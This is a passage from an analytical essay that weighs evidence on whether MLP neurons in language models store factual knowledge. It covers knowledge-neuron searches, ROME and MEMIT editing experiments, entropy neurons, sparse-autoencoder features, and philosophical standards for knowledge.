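The study's own editing method gives better evidence that neurons store facts. It scores each neuron as $\beta_1\mu - \beta_2\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the average of the neuron's scores across phrasings, $\sigma$ is their spread, and the two $\beta$s are adjustable weights. This favours neurons that matter for every phrasing. Erasing these neurons in Llama-3-8B carried over to other phrasings for 30% of the inconsistent facts, preserved 88% of unrelated answers and raised perplexity by only 9%. So even these facts have some neurons in common across phrasings, which searching one phrasing at a time can miss.

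### Neurons that recognise a name

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* provides stronger evidence against dependence on wording. Its authors looked for a neuron for each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities in Qwen2.5-7B. They used prompts such as "The location of Paris" and recorded activations at the last token of the name. If $z$ is a neuron's activation relative to its normal range, they ranked neurons by

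$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

so the top neuron is one that responds both strongly and steadily to the entity.

The top neuron for Barack Obama was neuron 10941 in layer 2, and it remained the top neuron for most misspellings of his name. The top neuron for the FBI also stayed the same after changes to the acronym, as did the one for Paris when the name was translated into other languages. These variants consist of different tokens, so a neuron that responded only to exact wording would be unlikely to respond to them all.

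There are exceptions. In the published list, "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" have the same neuron, 17460 in layer 2. The method reads activations at the last token of a name, which is probably the same in both, so this neuron seems to respond to the word rather than the entity.

The researchers then tested whether one neuron could bring back what the model knows about an entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the model an average entity vector at that position, and activated the entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five tokens in 63.3% of cases. When they activated another entity's neuron instead, this fell to 1.8%. The 63.3% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity separately.

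Such a neuron identifies the subject but not the relation, so it doesn't store a fact in Dai and colleagues' sense. It isn't tied to one output word either, since the answer depends on the question. Suppressing these neurons supports this reading. The researchers reversed the sign of each neuron's activation and increased its magnitude, a stronger intervention than setting the activation to zero. For 131 of the 200 entities, this impaired recall of facts about the entity without destabilising the model. The result is largely specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

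### Neurons for the next letter

The second test, which uses an unrelated prompt with the same answer, has received less attention. Dai and colleagues ran a similar test in BERT and found that the neurons for the Dublin fact responded only weakly to another sentence whose hidden word was "Dublin". This counts against the simplest form of the token hypothesis, in which a neuron is active whenever a certain word is expected.

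In later layers of newer models, however, important neurons often correspond to particular words. According to *ACE* (2025), a study of questions that require several facts in a row, the final layers produce output rather than store knowledge. The study found that the neurons with the highest importance scores corresponded closely to meaningful words in the vocabulary, while less important neurons were hard to interpret.

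The search also finds neurons for tasks that involve no facts about the world. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, used it to study how four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters spell out words, for instance by continuing "token: t o" with "k". They scored neurons with the same 20-step sum as Dai and colleagues. For each letter position, they kept the neurons that scored in the top 1% on at least 75% of 1,000 words.

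A neuron that passes this filter for the third letter can't be storing the spelling of one word, because the third letter is "k" in "token" and "n" in "language". It must contribute something common to spelling different words. In a second search, Hiraoka and Inui grouped the predictions by letter instead of position, and most of the neurons they found were near the final layers. These look more like neurons for an output token.

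Suppressing the neurons showed that they matter to some extent. When Hiraoka and Inui suppressed the 100 most influential neurons for one letter position in Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell substantially from the third letter onwards but only modestly for the first two. They didn't report the effect of suppressing 100 random neurons.

This doesn't rule out neurons for facts, since a method that works for letters can also work for capital cities. But it does mean that a neuron's appearance in the search results shows only that the neuron influenced a prediction.

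### The same neurons for Paris and Jupiter

In *Darkness Visible*, Peter Balogh reran the search on the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. Balogh singles out 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons by their activity on ordinary Wikipedia text. Seven of them are active on most tokens, and most of the others are often active together when the next token is hard to predict.

For 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons belonged to this group. By chance, we would expect $20 \times 27/3072$, or 0.18. Balogh acknowledges that this comparison exaggerates the result, because neurons in the group influence many predictions and the search selects influential neurons.

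The recurrence of individual neurons is better evidence. Eight of the 27 (2, 611, 1611, 2044, 2173, 2460, 2600 and 2910) were among the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. Together they contribute at least $8 \times 16/20 = 6.4$ of the average 7.3, so the other 19 rarely appear. A neuron that scores highly whether the answer is "Paris", "Berlin" or "Jupiter" isn't specific to any of those facts.

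But nearly 13 of each prompt's top 20 neurons lie outside the group. Balogh doesn't report whether these neurons change from one fact to another, so some could still be specific to a fact.

Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The probability rose for 17 of the prompts, hardly changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Dai and colleagues had found the opposite in BERT. Balogh argues that attention has already supplied the answer by this stage, while these neurons promote common words such as "the" and "in", so zeroing them leaves the answer with less competition. The answer does face competition in GPT-2 Small, which ranks "Paris" only fifth on the prompt about France.

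The direction of this effect is still puzzling. A high positive score means that a neuron raises the right answer's probability, so suppressing it should lower that probability. Balogh may have ranked the neurons by the size of their scores regardless of sign. The top 20 would then include neurons that lower the answer's probability, which Dai and colleagues' search discards. The neurons may also interact, so that suppressing 20 at once has a different effect from the one expected from their individual scores.

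Two further tests looked for facts in this layer. Balogh copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's. In all five pairs tested, this changed the probability of the first capital by less than 0.02 percentage points. The second test used just the combined output of the neurons outside the group of 27. This output placed the right answer among the top ten tokens for only 18 of 160 factual prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. Most of the successes were highly predictable phrases, such as "300,000 km per second".

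The results cover one layer of one small model, and the experiments with the search used only 20 prompts. Balogh leaves open whether the results apply to BERT, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, which would be impossible if the same eight neurons recurred for nearly every fact. Balogh also suggests that ROME changes how the model routes information rather than what it stores. But ROME edits a middle layer, and Balogh accepts that MLPs there may promote correct answers.

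The term "routing" is also stronger than the evidence. It suggests that the 27 neurons direct the rest of the layer, but Balogh describes the scheme as diagnostic, not causal. Perplexity changes by less than 0.1% when neuron 2123, the main indicator in the scheme, is set to zero.

### Neurons shared by facts and grammar

Four of Balogh's eight recurring neurons, including the three already mentioned for "himself", are also on the lists that Niu and colleagues published for grammar:

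| Neuron in layer 11 | Listed by Niu and colleagues for | Role proposed by Balogh |
|---|---|---|
| 1611 | "himself" | Promotes common function words |
| 2044 | "himself"; singular nouns after an adjective | Promotes common function words |
| 2910 | "himself" | Promotes common function words |
| 2173 | singular verbs | Suppresses wrong candidates |

Both papers use the smallest GPT-2 and count its layers from 0, so layer 11 is the last. Niu and colleagues also count neurons from 0. Balogh doesn't state where the neuron numbers start, but four exact matches would be very unlikely if the two numberings differed. The grammar lists contain about 20 different neurons from layer 11, so we would expect only about 0.05 matches with Balogh's eight by chance.

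In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identify one of the four, neuron 2910, as an "entropy neuron", one that changes how confident the model is without favouring a particular word. Three others they name, 584, 2123 and 2378, are also in Balogh's group of 27.

An entropy neuron works through the rescaling step before the output. The model divides its final vector $x$ by $s$, roughly the standard deviation of its coordinates, and then multiplies by the output matrix $U$. An entropy neuron adds a vector $n$ that the output matrix almost ignores, so $Un \approx 0$. The scores become

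$$\frac{U(x+n)}{s'} \approx \frac{Ux}{s'}$$

where $s'$ is the new standard deviation. If the neuron increases it, all the scores shrink by the same factor. Suppose "those" leads "that" by 2 points, which makes it $e^2$, or 7.4, times as probable. If $s'$ is 25% larger than $s$, the lead shrinks to 1.6 points and the ratio to 5.0. The order of the words stays the same.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation, once with the rescaling factor free to change and once with it held fixed. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for entropy neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA-2 7B.

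A neuron like this can score highly for almost any answer, because changing the model's confidence changes the probability of every word. That would explain why the search returns neuron 2910 for both "himself" and "Jupiter". It may also explain part of Balogh's 8-point rise, since removing a neuron that lowers confidence makes a leading answer more probable.

The two accounts of neuron 2910 don't fully agree. Balogh says it promotes function words, while Stolfo and colleagues find that it has little direct effect on any word. Stolfo and colleagues' account is more convincing here, because multiplying a neuron's value vector by the output matrix always produces a list of top words, even when all the effects are tiny.

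Confidence can't fully explain the overlap. It should matter as much for "herself" as for "himself", yet Niu and colleagues list none of the four neurons for "herself" or for plural verbs. Word frequency might account for the difference. Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. A neuron that raises the scores of common words would raise "himself" more than "herself" if "himself" is more common in the training text. This is a guess, but it could be tested with nouns that occur more often in the plural, such as "parents". A frequency neuron would raise the plural's score more, while a neuron for the singular should still raise the score of "parent" more.

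These shared neurons are weak evidence that facts and grammar share a mechanism, because adjusting confidence or favouring common words would presumably help with most other predictions too.

### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Another way to defend storage is to give up the idea that each fact has one set of neurons. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe "degenerate" knowledge neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B. These form separate sets, each of which is enough for the model to produce the same fact and can also help with other facts. The researchers grouped a fact's neurons by the strength of the connections between them, then kept the groups that could support the answer on their own.

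The researchers suppressed these sets of neurons one after another. The answer's probability generally fell by less than 20% while at least one set remained, and by about 40% to 60% once all were suppressed. This pattern could explain why suppressing a few neurons often has little effect. However, the researchers had kept only sets that could produce the answer alone, which made the pattern more likely.

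To see where a model changes when it learns, they also fine-tuned both models on deliberately false versions of facts. They then compared the neurons whose weights had changed most with the degenerate neurons for the old versions. The overlap was about 80% in GPT-2 and 82% in LLaMA-2, compared with 3.2% and 0.6% for random neurons.

This is a different kind of evidence from an edit, because the researchers didn't choose where training would make its changes. But some overlap follows from the mathematics. For a single token, the gradient that changes a neuron's value vector is

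$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = a_i\, g$$

where $L$ is the training error and $g$ is its gradient at the MLP's output. The attribution score also multiplies the activation by a gradient. Highly active neurons therefore tend both to score well in the search and to change during training, whatever the model is learning. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to these facts would show how much of the overlap is specific to them.

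Degenerate sets are compatible with either hypothesis, since they could be several copies of a fact or several patterns that happen to promote the same word. Rephrasing the prompt would help distinguish them, because a true copy should work for every phrasing.

### Features instead of neurons

Single neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis. Gemma-2 2B has about 240,000 MLP neurons and was trained on about two trillion tokens, so it probably has to use each neuron for many facts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares neurons with features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's activations. A feature can involve many neurons, and different features can share the same neuron.

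They tested two Gemma-2 models on facts from ParaRel. For each fact, they removed the selected neurons or features and measured how far the right answer's probability fell. They also had another language model predict when each neuron or feature would be active, and scored how easy it was to interpret by how well those predictions correlated with its actual activity.

| Unit | Fall in probability, 2B | Fall in probability, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
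|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 45% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Features of MLP activations | 73% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The last row isn't a fair comparison with neurons, because the residual stream also contains the output of attention and of all earlier layers. The middle row is a closer comparison, and features still have a much larger effect there. Some of that difference could come from the method. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and any error in the reconstruction may also affect the answer.

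To test how specific the features are, Chen and colleagues chose five relations, such as a person's position or a country's official language, and varied the share of input facts that belonged to them from 0% to 100%. The features for these relations were strongly active on the related facts and mostly inactive on the others, whereas the neurons did not separate the two. This shows that features can distinguish groups of relations, but a feature for "official language" still covers much more than the single fact that Brazil's official language is Portuguese.

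If these results hold, the neuron version of the thesis is wrong about the unit of storage, but the broader claim that MLPs store facts could still be true. Features need the same tests as neurons. A feature that promotes "Portuguese" might represent a fact about Brazil or a habit of completing sentences about languages, and we can only tell which by checking how it behaves across phrasings and on unrelated prompts.

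## Does editable grammar undermine the inference from editing to storage?

Editable grammar weakens the inference from editing to storage, but it doesn't show that MLPs hold no facts. A successful edit is evidence of storage only if edits fail more often in places that don't store the target, and researchers have found that edits can succeed in many places. Niu and colleagues go further and conclude that MLPs don't store knowledge at all. They reach this conclusion by combining two arguments with a demanding standard for what counts as knowledge.

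### Two arguments from the same experiments

The parity argument starts from a similarity between grammar and facts. The search finds a few neurons for "those horses", as it does for the capital of Ireland, and switching those neurons off shifts the probabilities in both cases. If a successful edit showed that the model stores a fact, edits shouldn't also succeed when the target is a rule of grammar.

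The weakness argument starts from failed edits. Switching off a number neuron seldom changed BERT's choice of determiner, and the neuron method often fails to insert a new fact. Niu and colleagues reason that if the shift in probability measures how much knowledge the neurons hold, the neurons hold too little of it, because the rest of the model still determines the answer. ROME almost always changes the answer, so the objection to it is that its edits seldom carry over to reversed statements and carry over to synonyms only about half the time.

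The first argument relies on edits that work and the second on edits that don't, but they are compatible if "work" means shifting probabilities in the first and changing answers in the second. Suppressing BERT's plural neuron reliably shifts probabilities but rarely changes answers.

### How much evidence is a successful edit?

Bayes' rule makes the parity argument more precise. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a certain place in the network stores the target, and let $S$ be a successful edit there. Then

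$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\text{not } H \mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often an edit succeeds in a place that stores the target with how often it succeeds in a place that doesn't. The table uses invented numbers and starts from a 50% probability of storage.

| Success if stored there | Success if not stored there | Likelihood ratio of a success | Probability of storage after a success | After a failure |
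|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 67% | 15% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Accepting the parity argument means accepting the last row, in which a failure is as uninformative as a success. Someone who accepts it can't also treat failures on the same test as evidence against storage, so the weakness argument needs a different test. Changing the answer might be that test, if it behaves more like the first row.

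In the last row, where parity holds, the probability of storage stays at 50%. If other evidence had already raised it to 80%, it would stay at 80%. Such other evidence includes Meng and colleagues' causal tracing and Dai and colleagues' finding that a fact's neurons respond to sentences expressing the fact. Parity removes the support that editing seemed to add, but it gives no reason to think that the facts are stored somewhere else.

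The row that applies depends on how often edits succeed in places that don't store the target. We can estimate this rate from grammar experiments only if we already know that the edited neurons don't store agreement. If BERT does keep part of its knowledge of plurals in neuron 1094, the effect of suppressing that neuron correctly indicates storage and doesn't count as a false alarm.

A cleaner control aims for the same target but edits a different place. Dai and colleagues applied their factual edits to randomly chosen neurons and never obtained the intended answer, which points towards the first row. But this control is weak, because a random neuron is often nearly inactive on the prompt, and changing its value vector then has little effect, whatever the neuron stores.

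Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used a stricter control, although they studied truthfulness and attention heads rather than single facts and MLPs. Their model was Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of the first Llama. For each of its 1,024 heads, they trained a classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones using the head's output, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Adding a fixed direction to the output of these heads made the model more truthful. The same kind of edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

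Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed direction with a trained edit, optimised to make truthful answers more probable relative to untruthful ones. At the selected heads, it worked about as well as the same training applied to all the heads. It often worked just as well at the random heads, including those where the simple edit had failed. The earlier difference had therefore come from the quality of the edit, which weakens the evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own.

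This is close to the last row of the table for sets of 16 heads, but not for single heads, because 19 of the 24 did worse. If an edit always succeeded at a head that stored truthfulness, a success would have a likelihood ratio of up to 4.8 (24/5). Truthfulness is also a broad tendency that many parts of a model might influence, whereas making the model place the Space Needle in Paris requires one particular answer. But ROME, like the trained edits, finds its new vector by optimisation, so its success may depend as much on the optimisation as on where the edit is made.

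### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts and MLPs. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly, and ran causal tracing on each one. ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9 of this model, but many facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and measured

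$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. The score is the share of the possible increase that the edit achieves. It averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer except the last.

If an edit worked by replacing what a layer stores, it should work best where the trace is strongest. At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

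These two percentages overstate the result. Scores were near the maximum at eight of the nine layers, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. The other experiments are more convincing because their scores had more room to vary. Hase and colleagues also used MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and set other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Measuring success on rephrased prompts or related subjects didn't change the conclusion.

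An edit can therefore succeed at a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that such an edit overrides information from other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The first version of the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), had similarly proposed that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, ROME should work across the middle of the network, but the proposal gives no reason to expect it to work at layer 1 or layer 25.

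Tracing measures which internal states carry a fact while the model reads a prompt, and editing tests where changing the weights can alter the answer. If these are different questions, as Hase and colleagues argue, then a successful edit is no evidence that tracing has found where the fact is stored, though tracing could still be right.

Niu and colleagues accept the result but reject Hase and colleagues' conclusion that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help people change its behaviour. (Elsewhere, Niu and colleagues attribute nearly the opposite conclusion to Hase and colleagues' study.) They blame the narrow focus on MLPs and expect that a fuller account, including attention and the whole circuit, would make models easier to control.

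The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Hase and colleagues say only that understanding a model "may not always" help with editing it, and they think it unlikely that such research will never improve editing. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, which includes an attention head, also gives Niu and colleagues some support, because swapping the circuit's activations reversed the model's preference between verb forms. But the swap affected only a single run and left the weights unchanged, so we still don't know whether tracing a circuit leads to better permanent edits.

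### Is grammar a form of knowledge?

A defender of the thesis can accept that grammar and facts are alike and conclude that MLPs store both. Linguists often call a speaker's command of grammar tacit knowledge. English speakers choose "those horses" over "that horses" without hesitation, though many couldn't state the rule. Mahowald and colleagues also use the word "knowledge" in their definition of formal competence. If agreement counts as knowledge, finding it in MLP neurons doesn't count against the thesis.

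This is a good reply to the parity argument if we know nothing more about the neurons. But it commits the defender to saying that BERT's two number neurons store the rule of number agreement, and the evidence counts against that. The search finds neither neuron when the noun is missing, and BERT usually still chooses the right determiner without them. The two neurons help BERT apply the rule to determiners, but they don't store it.

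The parity argument needs a case where an edit has the expected effect but the edited neurons don't store the whole rule, and grammar provides one. A defender of the thesis could say instead that these neurons store one part of what BERT uses for agreement, and that knowledge neurons store one part of what it uses to answer "Dublin". That is plausible, but it abandons the claim that a whole fact can be located in a handful of neurons.

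Tacit knowledge also raises the question of which tests are fair. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, and choosing the right determiner looks more like knowing how. Niu and colleagues object that ROME's grammatical edits fail under substitution *salva veritate*, which means replacing one expression with another without changing whether the sentence is true. But their example replaces "the authors" with "the pilots", which can easily change the truth of a sentence. The replacement does preserve grammatical number, which is the right thing to preserve when testing an agreement rule but has little to do with truth or with knowing a fact.

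### Knowing a fact and saying a word

Meng and colleagues have a more direct reply, because they never treated a changed answer as sufficient. The first version of their paper opens by distinguishing knowing a fact from saying words by rote, and names two hallmarks of knowledge: generalisation to rephrased prompts and specificity to one subject. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-J recommended a train to Rome for a traveller going from Berlin to the tower, and said the Vatican was across from the tower, although the edit mentioned neither trains nor the Vatican.

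They also compared ROME's edits to a middle MLP layer with edits to late attention layers on 350 facts. The attention edits tended to produce the new answer by rote, while ROME's generalised. If success also requires generalisation, editing fails at some locations, so the likelihood ratio should be above 1.

The comparison is useful, but it changes two things at once. ROME acts at the subject's name, so the model can use the new vector however the rest of the sentence is worded. A late attention edit acts close to the output, after the model has processed the wording of the question. ROME may therefore generalise better because it intervenes early and at the subject, rather than because it reaches the place where the model had stored the original fact.

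The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* repeated the Eiffel Tower edit and found that its effect depended heavily on the name. The model responded to prompts without the words "Eiffel Tower" as if nothing had changed. Asked in effect about the famous tower in Rome, it talked about the Colosseum, and prompts about Paris could still bring up the Eiffel Tower. In another test, an edit to what "cheese" is made from didn't carry over to the French word "fromage", but it sometimes affected "cheddar" or "gouda". The author warned that these results varied with the prompt. The results suggest that an edit spreads to names with similar internal vectors, whether or not a change in the concept should affect those names.

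CounterFact's specificity test is also incomplete. After an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in another city, the test checks that the model still places the Louvre in Paris, but not that its other facts about the Eiffel Tower are unchanged. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) adds a test of unrelated facts about the edited subject. Its editing method, which gives more weight to the relation, beat earlier methods by more than 30% on this test, so ordinary edits to a subject often disturb more than the intended fact.

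The two hallmarks also don't clearly separate facts from grammar, since Niu and colleagues' single edit to "the authors" would count as both general and specific. That edit carries over partly because of how ROME works, but the same is true when a factual edit carries over to rephrasings that keep the subject's name.

### What an edit leaves behind

The weakness argument does not account for models that may keep several copies of a fact, so that an edit changes only one of them. In the first row of the table, a failed edit lowered the probability of storage from 50% to 10%. Suppose that, because of the other copies, an edit in a place that stores the fact succeeds only 30% of the time. A failed edit then lowers the probability only to 44%, because edits usually fail whether or not the place stores the fact.

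There is good evidence that something of the old fact survives. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, edited thousands of facts in three models with ROME and MEMIT, then looked for a way to undo the edits without knowing which facts had changed. They trained a mask $K$, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix, and multiplied the two entry by entry. If $W$ is the original matrix and $\Delta$ is the edit, the result is

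$$(W + \Delta) \odot K = W \odot K + \Delta \odot K$$

A zero in the mask removes the whole weight, including its original value. The researchers used one mask for all the edits made to a model with a given method. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the mask removed 10% of the weights in the edited layer. Among edited facts not used to train the mask, the share for which the model preferred the original answer rose from 0.2% to 82%. Across the three models and two methods, this share after masking ranged from 68% to 82%.

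The mask can't contain the answers to facts it wasn't trained on, so that information must have survived in the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress facts rather than erase them. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was about 35 times its normal size, and later attention layers then responded much more strongly. The average probability of the answer was 0.045 for original facts and 0.87 for edited ones. Applying the mask removed most of this excess. Applying it during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%, so ROME depends heavily on the masked weights but can sometimes succeed without them.

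This result helps the defender answer the weakness argument. If the old fact is still there, an edit's failure to change related answers is weak evidence about whether MLPs had stored it. But the result also counts against the argument from editing. An edit that succeeds by sending an unusually strong signal need not act on the stored fact, so its success is poor evidence that the fact was in the edited matrix.

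The experiment doesn't show where the surviving information is, either. The mask leaves about 90% of the original matrix in place, and ROME doesn't change the other layers, so the old answer could come from the edited layer, other layers or both. Holmov and colleagues point out that the later MLPs behave much the same for original and edited facts, which is indirect evidence that other layers contribute.

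*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) shows what happens when an edit does reach a fact's only copy. One of the paper's models has an addressable memory, a separate store that the model reads whenever it needs a fact, including in the second step of a two-step question. Editing a fact in this memory also changed the answers that depend on it in 78% to 92% of cases, measured on facts that all the compared models knew. Among facts that the memory model held with high confidence, the figure was 98.9%.

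So the consequences of an edit mostly follow when a model uses one store for every purpose, but they mostly didn't when Dong and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B with MEMIT. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that an ordinary transformer doesn't keep each fact in a single place that it uses for every question. This counts against the neuron version of the thesis, in which a few neurons hold the fact, but it is compatible with MLPs that hold several partial copies, each used for some kinds of question.

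### Which standard of knowledge?

Niu and colleagues also deny that the edited patterns count as knowledge, because editing them doesn't bring the model's answers on synonyms and reversed statements into line. They trace this standard to Aristotle, but philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) collected five definitions, adapted them to language models and asked 105 people, about half philosophers and a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each. The table leaves out respondents who chose the middle of the scale, and most cells show only the larger of the two remaining groups, those who agreed and those who disagreed.

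| To know something is to have | Must one also believe what follows from it? | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| a true belief within a coherent system of beliefs | Yes, all of it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| a justified true belief | No | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state that can't be broken down further | No | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| a true belief reached through intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | No | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
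| a true belief that leads to other correct and relevant beliefs | Yes, the relevant part, in most cases | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Niu and colleagues' two tests fit the first and last definitions. Fierro and colleagues formalise the second and fourth, which were the most popular overall, without requiring consistency. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because its questions didn't explain the requirement about consequences. It does show that someone can reject the standard Niu and colleagues use and still hold a widely accepted view of knowledge.

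The original papers' case is no stronger. Dai and colleagues' criterion for knowledge, a correctly filled blank, satisfies none of the stricter definitions. Fierro and colleagues note that editing research in general counts a correct completion as knowledge before the edit, but afterwards expects the model to produce the new fact even when the prompt is rephrased.

Taken literally, the first definition is impossible for a person to meet, because anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them. Fierro and colleagues give a more everyday example with Llama-3-8B. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Plenty of people who know what a platypus is would say the same. These answers are inconsistent, so by the first definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. By the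 last definition it does, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is reliable in nearly every case.

People can also fail to recognize a fact they know when a word is replaced by a synonym. One of Niu and colleagues' test prompts replaces "toothache" with the medical term "odontalgia". Someone who has never seen that word can still know that dentists treat toothaches. Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have used cases like this to show that replacing a term with another for the same thing can make a true report of what a person knows false. For example, a person may know that the morning star is bright without knowing that Venus is, although they are the same object. Substitution is therefore an odd test of knowledge unless the person also knows that the two expressions mean the same thing.

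Reversal is a fairer test. *But is it really in Rome?* observes that a person who hears that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome understands at once that Rome has the Eiffel Tower. People would pass easy reversal items, and edited models usually fail them. But the edited statements are false, and four of the five definitions allow knowledge only of what is true, so an edit could at best give a model a false belief. To find out whether a model has knowledge, we would have to apply the tests to true facts that it learned in training.

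Storing a fact is also different from knowing it. A printed phone book lists numbers by surname, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to find the owner of a number or who looks under a nickname. It would fail Niu and colleagues' tests of reversal and synonyms, yet we can point to the line where each number is stored. MLPs could store facts in the same limited way and need the rest of the model to use them. The failures on reversal and synonyms are good evidence that ROME doesn't give a model knowledge of a new fact, but they don't show whether the MLPs had stored the old one.
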